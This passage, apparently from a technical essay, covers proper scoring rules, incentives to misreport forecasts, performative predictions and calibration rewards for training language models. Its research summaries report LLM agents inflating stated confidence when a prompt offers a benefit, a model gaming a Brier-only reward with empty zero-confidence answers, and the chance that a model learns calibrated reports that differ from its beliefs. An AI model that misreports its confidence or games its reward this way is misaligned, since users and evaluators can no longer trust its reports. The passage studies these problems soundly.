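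The group with the details gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the group without them. The difference was larger when the true probability was not 0.5, at 52.8% versus 20.3%. Most of the informed group's false reports moved toward 0.5. Participants in another group learned the chances only gradually, from feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from about 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

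People misreported partly because they found it hard to combine the two chances into one. When Danz and colleagues provided a calculator that did so, the rate of false reports fell to 32.5%. Some participants also seem to have wanted insurance against the less likely result. Lowering the report from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the chance of the prize from 36% to 51% if the unlikely urn comes up, and reduces it only from 96% to 91% if the likely one does. This looks attractive to anyone who doesn't weight the two changes by their probabilities, but it reduces the overall chance of the prize by one percentage point. Risk aversion does not explain the misreporting, because participants' risk attitudes, which the experimenters measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

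These distortions can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on men's and women's willingness to compete. Men were more overconfident than women, as in the original experiment, when participants did not see the details of how they would be paid for their stated beliefs, but the difference disappeared when they did. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon later compared lottery payments with simple unpaid questions online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, reports that the theoretical advantages of lottery payments did not always produce better data.

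All of this evidence concerns people. A language model receives no money, so it has no obvious reason to insure itself against a low payment. It could still respond badly to a description of the incentives. Anyone who adds the Brier formula to a prompt to make the model more honest should compare the results with those from a prompt without it.

### Outside interests

A forecaster may also care about what other people do after reading the forecast. People who get wet without warning probably complain more than people who carry an umbrella they don't need, so a weather broadcaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. The Brier score does little to discourage this, because a forecaster with a credence of 0.05 who reports 0.2 raises their expected penalty by only 0.0225.

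*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with the weather at 42 places over 14 months. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day nearly 5,000 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. The channel also seemed to avoid 50% forecasts. For rain eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times.

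Bickel and Kim explain this pattern by the channel's procedures, though it also fits a commercial motive. Its meteorologists edited a description, such as "partly cloudy", and software then made the smallest change to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new description. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry and apparently treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. The lack of 50% forecasts came mainly from the computer models, since people rarely edited anything more than six days ahead. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, also attribute the channel's performance to its policies and tools. If a meteorologist believed the probability was 0.05 and the software published 0.2, the forecast was a misreport even if nobody intended it.

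Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a forecaster who has a stake in how the forecast is used. A mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the kickback is worth 0.05 on the scale of the Brier score. A forecaster with a credence of 0.35 can report just over 0.4, lose about 0.0025 in expected score and gain 0.05. A forecaster with any credence between about 0.18 and 0.4 expects a net gain from exaggerating up to the threshold.

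The mayor can remove this incentive by paying the forecaster 0.05 whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster then gets the same benefit from either venue, and only the Brier score depends on its report. More generally, Boutilier proves that reporting honestly is the forecaster's best strategy exactly when the payment and the forecaster's private benefit add up to a proper score.

This requires the mayor to know how much the kickback is worth. If she underestimates it by 0.01, the forecaster will still exaggerate when its credence is within 0.1 of the threshold. But her loss is limited, because she is nearly indifferent between the venues when the chance of rain is near the threshold. Boutilier derives bounds on the misreport and the loss, and shows that a steeper penalty is needed only near the thresholds. These results don't help a mayor who doesn't know that the forecaster has a stake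 in the hall.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the scheme to language models. Six agents each propose a source for answering a query, and a coordinator selects the two that state the highest confidence. If selection brings a benefit b, and the agent's payoff includes the Brier score multiplied by η, then exaggerating by d to get selected is worthwhile whenever

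b > ηd²

However large η is, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by exaggerating.

In the experiment, agents stated their confidence on 200 queries, then stated it again under different payoffs, with the proposals and evidence unchanged. When the payoff depended only on selection, stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier term reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

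Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report but did not identify the best one. With a Brier term but no compensation, reports differed from the initial confidence by 0.325 on average. Boutilier's compensation reduced the difference to 0.007 and the share of agents crossing the cutoff from 75.3% to 2.1%. A more elaborate scheme, which also charges each agent for the value of the proposals it displaces, cut that share to 0.8%, but reports were slightly further from the initial confidence. In a simulation where the designers misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the elaborate scheme selected the right agents 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for Boutilier's compensation.

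This is direct evidence that language models exaggerate when a prompt describes a benefit from doing so, but weaker evidence that compensation makes them honest. The experiment measured each agent's credence by its own earlier statement, which may itself have been a misreport, and the good results depended on the calculator. Agents with a Brier term but no compensation differed from their initial confidence by 0.225 without the calculator and 0.325 with it. Agents may have used the calculator to work out that exaggerating would benefit them. If so, models that calculate better unaided would need more accurate compensation.

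### Forecasts that choose the action

Many decisions affect the outcome being forecast, unlike those of Boutilier's mayor, who cannot change the weather. A decision-maker may ask for one forecast per action and then take the action with the best forecast. Only that forecast gets a score, because nobody finds out what the other actions would have led to. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can reward a forecaster for misreporting even if it has no interest in the decision.

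Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast of success. The forecaster knows that product A would succeed with probability 0.5 and product B with probability 0.25. This example is adapted from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025).

| Report for A | Report for B | Company launches | Chance of success | Expected Brier penalty |
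|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | 0.19 |

By understating A's prospects, the forecaster steers the company toward B, whose result is easier to predict. This halves the company's chance of success but improves the forecaster's score. The forecaster's record would also look perfect, because products like B succeed 25% of the time, as it predicts, and the company never launches A, the product it misreported.

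Chen and colleagues offer one solution, which is to choose partly at random. The company could launch the favored product 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and divide each score by the probability of the launch that produced it. The division cancels out the launch probabilities, so the forecaster's expected penalty is the sum of its expected penalties for both products, whichever one the company favors. Honest reports give 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and understating A as 0.2 raises this to 0.53. The drawback is that the company must sometimes launch the product it thinks is worse. Choosing the worse option at random is hard to justify when the decision is whether to perform a dangerous operation.

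Another repair is to pay the forecaster if the launch succeeds. The forecaster then has an incentive to get A launched but no incentive to report accurate probabilities, since reporting 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B leads to the same launch as the honest 0.5 and 0.25. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score makes honesty the best policy for the chosen action's forecast. The added score must be too small to outweigh the difference between the actions' chances of success, so the company needs to know roughly how large that difference is. For example, the forecaster could receive 1 for a success plus 0.2 times (1 − Brier penalty). Honest reports then earn 0.65 in expectation, compared with 0.62 for reporting 0.9 for A and 0.41 for steering the company to B. The forecaster can still report any probability for B that is below its forecast for A, because doing so doesn't change its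 payment.

These results are theorems about an ideal forecaster, but language models are often used in the same situation. A user who asks a model to compare several plans, and then carries out the one with the highest stated chance of success, can check only that plan's forecast. A good record on the chosen plans therefore cannot rule out dishonest forecasts for the rejected ones, although this does not show that models make them.

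### Forecasts that change the event

A *performative forecast* changes the probability of the event it predicts once it is published. A forecast of a bank run, for example, may lead people to withdraw their money. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.2 + 0.6r, where r is the forecaster's report, and the forecaster knows this. The forecaster's credence then depends on what it reports, and the only honest report is r = 0.5, which matches the probability of a run after publication.

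To find the expected Brier penalty, substitute 0.2 + 0.6r for the credence p in p − 2pr + r²:

0.2 + 0.2r(1 − r)

The expected penalty is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.20 at r = 0 or r = 1, so the honest report of 0.5 has the worst expected score. A run happens 20% of the time if the forecaster calls it impossible and 80% of the time if the forecaster calls it certain. Both reports are wrong by 0.2, but they make the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it. The Brier score is proper only because the forecaster normally cannot change the p(1 − p) part of its penalty, but here the forecaster's report changes p.

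A weaker influence produces a smaller misreport. If the honest report is 0.7 and the event's probability moves by 0.2 for each unit of change in the report, the best report is about 0.77, and the event then has a probability of 0.71. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, derive general limits on this gap between the report and the resulting probability. When the influence is linear, as here, the gap under the Brier score is at most half the influence. It also never exceeds 0.25, because a forecast tends to be accurate when the event's probability follows it very closely.

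Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, including the Brier score, there are cases where the only honest report is not the best one. They also show that if a forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. In their simulations of 948 random influences on events with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the reported and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

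For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the event. But the score must penalize the same misreport absurdly more at some probabilities than at others, as if a human expert stood to lose millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee has such unequal penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

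Even a perfectly honest forecaster may not choose the forecast that leads to the best outcome. In another of their examples, publishing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would make the actual chance match the forecast. The 10% and 90% forecasts earn the same Brier score on average, so the score gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, which would make a run much less likely.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids it in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what the forecaster optimizes. The forecaster treats the current probability as fixed and reports it, then observes how publication changed the probability and reports the new value. It never chooses a report for its effect on the world, and repeating these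 steps leads it to the honest report. In the first example, a forecaster that starts with a report of 1 moves to 0.8, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.56, and eventually settles at 0.5.

Sometimes no honest report exists because the report itself changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a major outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A high forecast therefore prevents the outbreak it predicts, and a low one allows an outbreak to happen. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making *conditional* forecasts, such as "certain without distancing, impossible with it". These are true whatever the government does, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision about distancing. If a forecast could also change people's behavior directly,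 conditioning on the government's decision would not be enough.

With conditional forecasts, an honest answer always exists, but a proper score may not reward it. The forecaster can still use its report to influence which condition arises, as it did with the two products. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can influence the choice in arbitrary ways, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones always rewards a correct forecast, even for the condition that occurs. For example, suppose one action has a 0.5 probability of success and another has a 0.1 probability. Correct forecasts lead to the first action, but overstating the second action's probability as 0.2 leads to the second. The expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for the correct forecasts and 0.10 for the false one.

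Their way around this is to stop rewarding predictability. The evaluator estimates how far the forecast is from the actual probability, without including the p(1 − p) part. If a forecast f applies to n cases and the event occurs in a fraction g of them, the estimate for the Brier score is

(g − f)² − g(1 − g)/(n − 1)

The subtraction removes the error that chance adds to g. In the bank-run example, the expected value is 0 for the honest report of 0.5 and 0.04 for reports of 0 and 1, so the honest report now scores best. But the evaluator needs at least two cases under the same forecast and condition. This is feasible for daily traffic on a road, but not for a single election.

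The results on performative forecasts come from theorems and simulations, not from experiments on language models. A model tested on questions that have already resolved cannot influence the answers. A model whose forecasts reach many investors or voters might influence outcomes, but it would have a reason to misreport only if it also chose its reports for their effect on its score. Whether it does so depends on how its developers trained it.

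## Training language models on proper scores

When developers train a language model by reward, the reward determines which reports become more common. For questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Even a very weak guess therefore has a higher average reward than admitting doubt: a model that is 10% sure of an answer receives 0.1 on average for giving it and 0 for writing "I don't know".

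Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way benchmarks are scored helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher on most current benchmarks than one that says when it is unsure, because these benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They recommend changing how the main benchmarks score expressions of doubt, since adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave the larger incentive to guess in place.

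A reward for correctness alone also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. After training for correctness alone, it got 63% of the test questions right, and its stated confidence had a Brier score and an ECE of 0.37 each. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would get the same values. On other kinds of question, this training raised the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

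A reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" makes abstaining the better choice whenever the credence is below 0.5. In the same experiment, this reward lowered the ECE only to 0.31, probably because it depends only on whether the credence is above or below 0.5.

### Adding a Brier term

The method that Damani and colleagues propose is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and then a confidence q that the answer is correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

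c − (q − c)²

For an answer that has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

Once the model has written its answer, p is fixed and q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. The reward is therefore proper for the stated confidence. The highest expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by also giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with p = 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 if it states 1.

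Without the correctness term, the model could improve its score by deliberately giving wrong answers, as it could under ECE. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even when the reward includes a term for correctness. If a correct answer earns 1, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

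Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question. The model trained with the Brier score kept predicting the next draw, and was right 34% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. On the paragraph questions, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not start giving invalid answers, and it got 59.5% right. Training can therefore fail to find a dishonest strategy even when that strategy would earn a higher reward.

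With the Brier term, the model got 62.1% of the paragraph questions right, almost as many as with the correctness reward alone. Its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and its Brier score was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would have a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the improvement comes from lowering the average confidence. Only about 0.025 comes from telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar kinds of question the ECE was still 0.21, though less than half that of the model trained on correctness alone.

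### Five proper rewards compared

Forecasts of public events are simpler to reward, because the model doesn't choose which event the score depends on. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five strictly proper scores as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and 965 for testing. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. During training it attempted each question eight times, and the algorithm made the better-scoring attempts more likely.

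Three of the rewards were the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), came from the beta family, which generalizes the Brier score. The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, whereas Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds and Beta(8,8) to those near 0.5.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated why each trained model improved, using the bias-information-noise decomposition (Satopää, Tetlock and others, 2021). *Bias* is a tendency to report probabilities that are too high or too low on average. *Information* is variation in the reported probabilities that correlates with the outcomes. *Noise* is variation that does not, as when a model gives the same question 20% on one attempt and 45% on the next. Murphy's reliability term mixes bias and noise.

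To separate them, the method assumes that each event occurs if a hidden quantity with a bell-shaped distribution is above a threshold. The forecaster's reading of this quantity can be shifted (bias), only partly related to the true value (limited information) or scattered at random (noise). A statistical model estimates the size of each from the reports and outcomes. The last three columns of the table show how much each contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. Negative values mean that the component got worse.

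| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | – | – | – |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Training with each of the five rewards significantly improved the model's Brier score. The event occurred in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always gave that base rate would score 0.204. Training with the Brier reward more than doubled the model's lead over this forecaster, from 0.018 to 0.039. Lower bias nearly always contributed most to the improvement, meaning that the average reported probability moved closer to the base rate. This could happen because the model's beliefs changed or because only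 its reports did.

The ranking of the rewards is much less certain, because each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds each, the order reversed, with the logarithmic reward averaging a better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). Scores with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682 across seeds, a wider range than the gap between the best four rewards in the table. The logarithmic reward still had the lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although one of its three runs had an ECE of 0.063.

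The difference in error profiles also appeared in the repetition, with more information under the Brier reward and less noise under the logarithmic one. The choice of score may not be the direct cause. In the main comparison, the two models with the most information also wrote the longest responses, averaging about 1,100 and 2,700 tokens, while the others averaged fewer than 800. These two models may have had more information because they reasoned for longer. The study also used only one base model, one set of questions and one group of training settings.

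### How an optimizer can undo a proper score

A proper reward encourages honest reports only if the training algorithm preserves that incentive. The popular algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with positive results become more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average doesn't change which report the training favors, but dividing by the standard deviation can.

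The problem arises because all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and the model's reports are scattered around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under the Brier reward, a small increase in a report raises the reward at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 if the event occurs and lowers it at a rate of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 if it does not. These effects cancel on average, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6, so the reward does not push the reports up or down on average.

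The same rates determine how much the rewards vary within a group. Their standard deviation is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 if the event occurs and 1.6 × 0.01 = 0.016 if it does not. Dividing by these standard deviations makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The event occurs four times as often as not, so the net push is upward.

To find the new target, divide the probability of each outcome by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

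(0.8/0.004) / (0.8/0.004 + 0.2/0.016) = 200/212.5 ≈ 0.94

At this point in training, the algorithm therefore pushes the reports toward a target of 0.94, as an undistorted Brier reward would if that were the event's probability. The target moves with the reports. When the reports are narrowly scattered, the target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current report, here 4 × 4 = 16. Once the reports reach 0.94, the target's odds are 4 × 16 = 64, a probability of about 0.985, and the process continues toward 1. In effect, the division has turned the Brier score into absolute error, which is improper.

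*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified this bias for yes-or-no events. The calculation assumes large groups and leaves out a tiny constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation. If the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rewards vary equally under both outcomes and the target stays at 0.8. The bias appears as the reports gather on one side of 0.5.

In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes", and a logarithmic reward. With division by the standard deviation, reports went to 0.99 for every category with a probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category below it. The ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a particular gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments.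 The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault. Two other common training algorithms, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated reports.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible answers. With more than two answers, the distortion can also flatten the reported probabilities or shift probability between answers. The paper's system, AlphaBet, trains a model to search a news archive, read articles and forecast the same event on several dates, using only articles available by each date. The training set contained 1,028 events from Polymarket.

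Without the division, AlphaBet's training improved the open model GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. These scores use Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668. AlphaBet's gain came partly from finding better evidence and partly from reporting better probabilities.

Ye and colleagues also trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the algorithm divided by the standard deviation. The table shows their results on 3,188 forecasts, with invalid forecasts given the worst possible score.

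| Reward | Division | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse under both rewards. With the Brier reward, invalid forecasts account for about half of the gap in Brier scores, which shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.04 without them. The pair trained with the logarithmic reward had few invalid forecasts and a gap of the same size, so formatting errors cannot be the main explanation there. With the division, the logarithmic reward made the model's Brier score worse than before training, even though the reward itself was meant to be proper. Among valid forecasts, accuracy did not differ significantly within either pair. The division mainly harmed reliability, and the reports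 were too extreme.

Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both left out the division, so this bias does not affect their results.

### Smaller departures from a proper reward

Developers often limit the logarithmic score to avoid infinite penalties, and the method they choose can affect whether an honest report scores best. Turtel and colleagues raise any report below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring it. A forecaster with a credence of 0.0005 then does equally well with any report from 0 to 0.001, so the honest report is among the best. Ye and colleagues limit only the penalty, so a report of 0 still earns the full reward if the event doesn't happen. The same forecaster gains by reporting 0 rather than 0.0005, but only by about 0.0005 in expected score.

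Training also penalizes models for answers that a program cannot read. These penalties are harmless if the model can give its best forecast in a valid format and an invalid answer never has a lower expected penalty than that forecast. If the penalty for an invalid answer were only 0.1 under the Brier score, a model with a credence of 0.5 would score better by giving one than by forecasting honestly, which has an expected penalty of 0.25. Turtel and colleagues therefore set the penalty for an invalid answer at least as high as the penalty for the worst valid forecast.

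Many developers penalize a model for drifting from its original version during training, which can preserve the original's miscalibration. Under the usual form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each report by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty's weight. Suppose the original model reports 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.7 otherwise, for an event with a probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 improves the expected Brier score by 0.04. With β = 0.04, the best policy would still report 0.9 about 77% of the time, but with β = 0.001 it would almost never report 0.9. Turtel and colleagues omitted the penalty to avoid preserving miscalibration. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 in the gene experiment and still obtained good calibration.

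### Credence and the trained report

Training on a proper score selects policies whose reports score well against actual outcomes on the training questions, not against the model's own expectations. A Brier reward would therefore move the building-projects model's reports from its credence of 0.9 toward the observed frequency of 0.7. The reward would be the same whether training lowered the credence to 0.7, which would leave the model honest, or taught the model to write 0.7 while it continued to act as if the probability were 0.9.

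A report can also become calibrated without any separate credence behind it. The "model" in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation was a table with one adjustable number for each combination of category and possible report. Training on the logarithmic score made its reports almost perfectly calibrated, even though the table had no beliefs about the questions to hide before training.

Language models are much more complex than this table, and they may already encode how likely they are to be right. If so, learning to report that likelihood might be the easiest way to earn the reward. Some of Damani and colleagues' results fit this idea. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge, from the written solutions, whether the first model's answers were correct. On the paragraph questions, the second copy had a Brier score of 0.22, almost as good as the 0.21 of the model trained to state its own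 confidence. On unfamiliar kinds of question it did worse, scoring 0.27 against 0.21. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model stating its own confidence may benefit from access to the internal representations it used to solve the problem, but that its written reasoning about uncertainty or the changing conditions of training could also explain the difference.

Their consistency test gave less favorable results. They had the trained model answer the same question several times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be correct, so a single coherent set of credences could not total more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on the paragraph questions but often higher on unfamiliar ones, so either some of the reports were not honest or the model's credences changed between attempts.

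## Why outcomes alone cannot show dishonesty

A model that learns to write 0.7 while still believing 0.9 has the same forecasting record as one that has come to believe 0.7, so honesty is hard to judge from forecasts and outcomes. The worked example illustrates this with 100 forecasts, in which events given probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 occurred 20%, 50% and 70% of the time. We will compare three models, assuming that these frequencies were also the best probabilities the evidence could support.

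Model A has credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and reports them, so it is honest but overconfident. Model B has correct credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 but exaggerates them, reporting 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Model C has the same overconfident credences as A but reports 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Model | Credences | Reports | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.0444 | 0.218 |
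| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.0444 | 0.218 |
| C | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | 0.0444 | 0.202 |

A and B give the same report on every question, so no calculation from reports and outcomes can tell them apart, however many questions they answer. Statisticians call this an identification problem because different values of the unknown quantity, here the credence, produce the same data.

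Model C looks perfectly calibrated, although it misreports on 70 of the 100 questions. An honest model with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 would have the same record.

Meteorologists have long known about this limit. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated a forecast's *consistency* with the forecaster's judgement from its *quality*, meaning how well it matches the weather. Consistency in this sense is honesty. Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, but wrote that they could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. They recommended replacing single scores with a full table of how often each forecast occurred with each observation. Apart from changes over time, that table contains everything relevant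 to a forecast's quality, but it would be the same for A and B.

### How belief error and misreport combine

Let q be the best probability the evidence supports, c the model's credence and d its misreport, so that the report is c + d. Even a report of q has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q). The excess over that is the squared distance from the report to q:

(c + d − q)² = (c − q)² + d² + 2d(c − q)

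The first term is the loss from the belief error, and the second is the loss the misreport would add if the credence were correct. The third is negative when the misreport and the belief error have opposite signs, and if it outweighs the second, the misreport improves the score.

In the building-projects example, q is 0.7 and c is 0.9. If the model reports 0.8, then d is −0.1 and the excess is 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.01. The honest report has an excess of 0.04, so the misreport lowers the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.22. The honest report still has the lower expected penalty when calculated from the model's own credence.

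A misreport improves the score whenever it shifts the forecast in the opposite direction to the error in the belief and is less than twice as large as that error. Here, every report between 0.5 and 0.9 scores better than the honest one.

Averaging the three terms over the 100 forecasts gives these values:

| Model | Belief error term | Misreport term | Combined term | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
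| A | 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| B | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.016 | 0.016 | −0.032 | 0 |

The evaluator can calculate only the last column. For example, reports of 0.9 were 0.2 above the observed frequency of 0.7. The model could have believed 0.9 and reported it honestly, believed 0.8 and exaggerated by 0.1, or believed 0.7 and exaggerated by 0.2. It could also have believed 0.6, which is too low, and exaggerated by 0.3. Another proper score would not help, because the excess penalty depends only on the report and the best probability, not on the credence.

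### The same problem in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they test whether professional forecasters use information rationally. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) studied 108 participants in a long-running survey, each of whom had forecast US output growth in at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them forecast too little growth on average. The usual test assumes that forecasters try to minimize their squared error, and close to 30% of the participants failed it at the 5% level.

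A forecaster who fails the test may have used information badly, or may have deliberately aimed low because they considered overestimates worse than underestimates. When Elliott and colleagues allowed for forecasters weighing the two errors differently, the failure rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance. A moderate difference was usually enough. In most of their estimates, an overestimate was between 1 and 2.3 times as bad as an underestimate of the same size.

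They also found a counterpart to Model C. The usual test can miss even a very large mistake in using information if the forecaster treats some errors as worse than others and this happens to offset the mistake.

Their own test makes some progress by assuming that each forecaster has one fixed ratio between the two costs. It checks whether that ratio can explain the errors whatever information was available, such as the previous quarter's error. Information the forecaster had ignored would tend to imply a different ratio. The test is weak with so few forecasts per person, so passing it is not good evidence of rationality. Aiming low was not necessarily dishonest either, since the survey never specified whether forecasters should give an average, a median or the most likely value.

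An evaluator could make a similar assumption about a language model, for example that it always exaggerates by the same rule. But the evidence for a misreport would then be only as good as the evidence for that assumption. It is also much harder to say what a language model gains from a high or low forecast than what a bank gains from one.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, a system that searches a news archive before forecasting. They divide forecasting errors in a way that seems to isolate misreporting. They compare three probabilities: the best forecast from everything in the archive by the date of the forecast, the best forecast from the articles the model actually read, and the forecast the model reported. The *information gap* is the expected loss from the difference between the first two, and the *reporting gap* is the expected loss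 from the difference between the last two.

Suppose the articles a model has read support a probability of 0.7, while the full archive would support 0.9 in half of such cases and 0.5 in the other half. The information gap under the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. If the model reports 0.9, the reporting gap is also 0.04. The total is 0.08, which is the average of (0.9 − 0.9)² and (0.9 − 0.5)².

These two gaps add without a cross term because the differences between the archive's forecasts and 0.7 average to zero. Belief errors and misreports need not average out this way.

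This calculation does not use the model's credence. The reporting gap is 0.04 whether the model misread the articles and sincerely believes 0.9, or read them correctly, believes 0.7 and exaggerates. The reporting gap is therefore the whole excess penalty from the earlier equation, with q as the best probability given the articles read. It can be large for an honest model and zero for a dishonest one, despite its name.

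Nobody knows the best forecast for a real event, so Ye and colleagues investigated the two gaps by swapping the evidence that models forecast from. They saved one set of articles that the model found before training and another that it found after, then asked several models to forecast from each set without further searching. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

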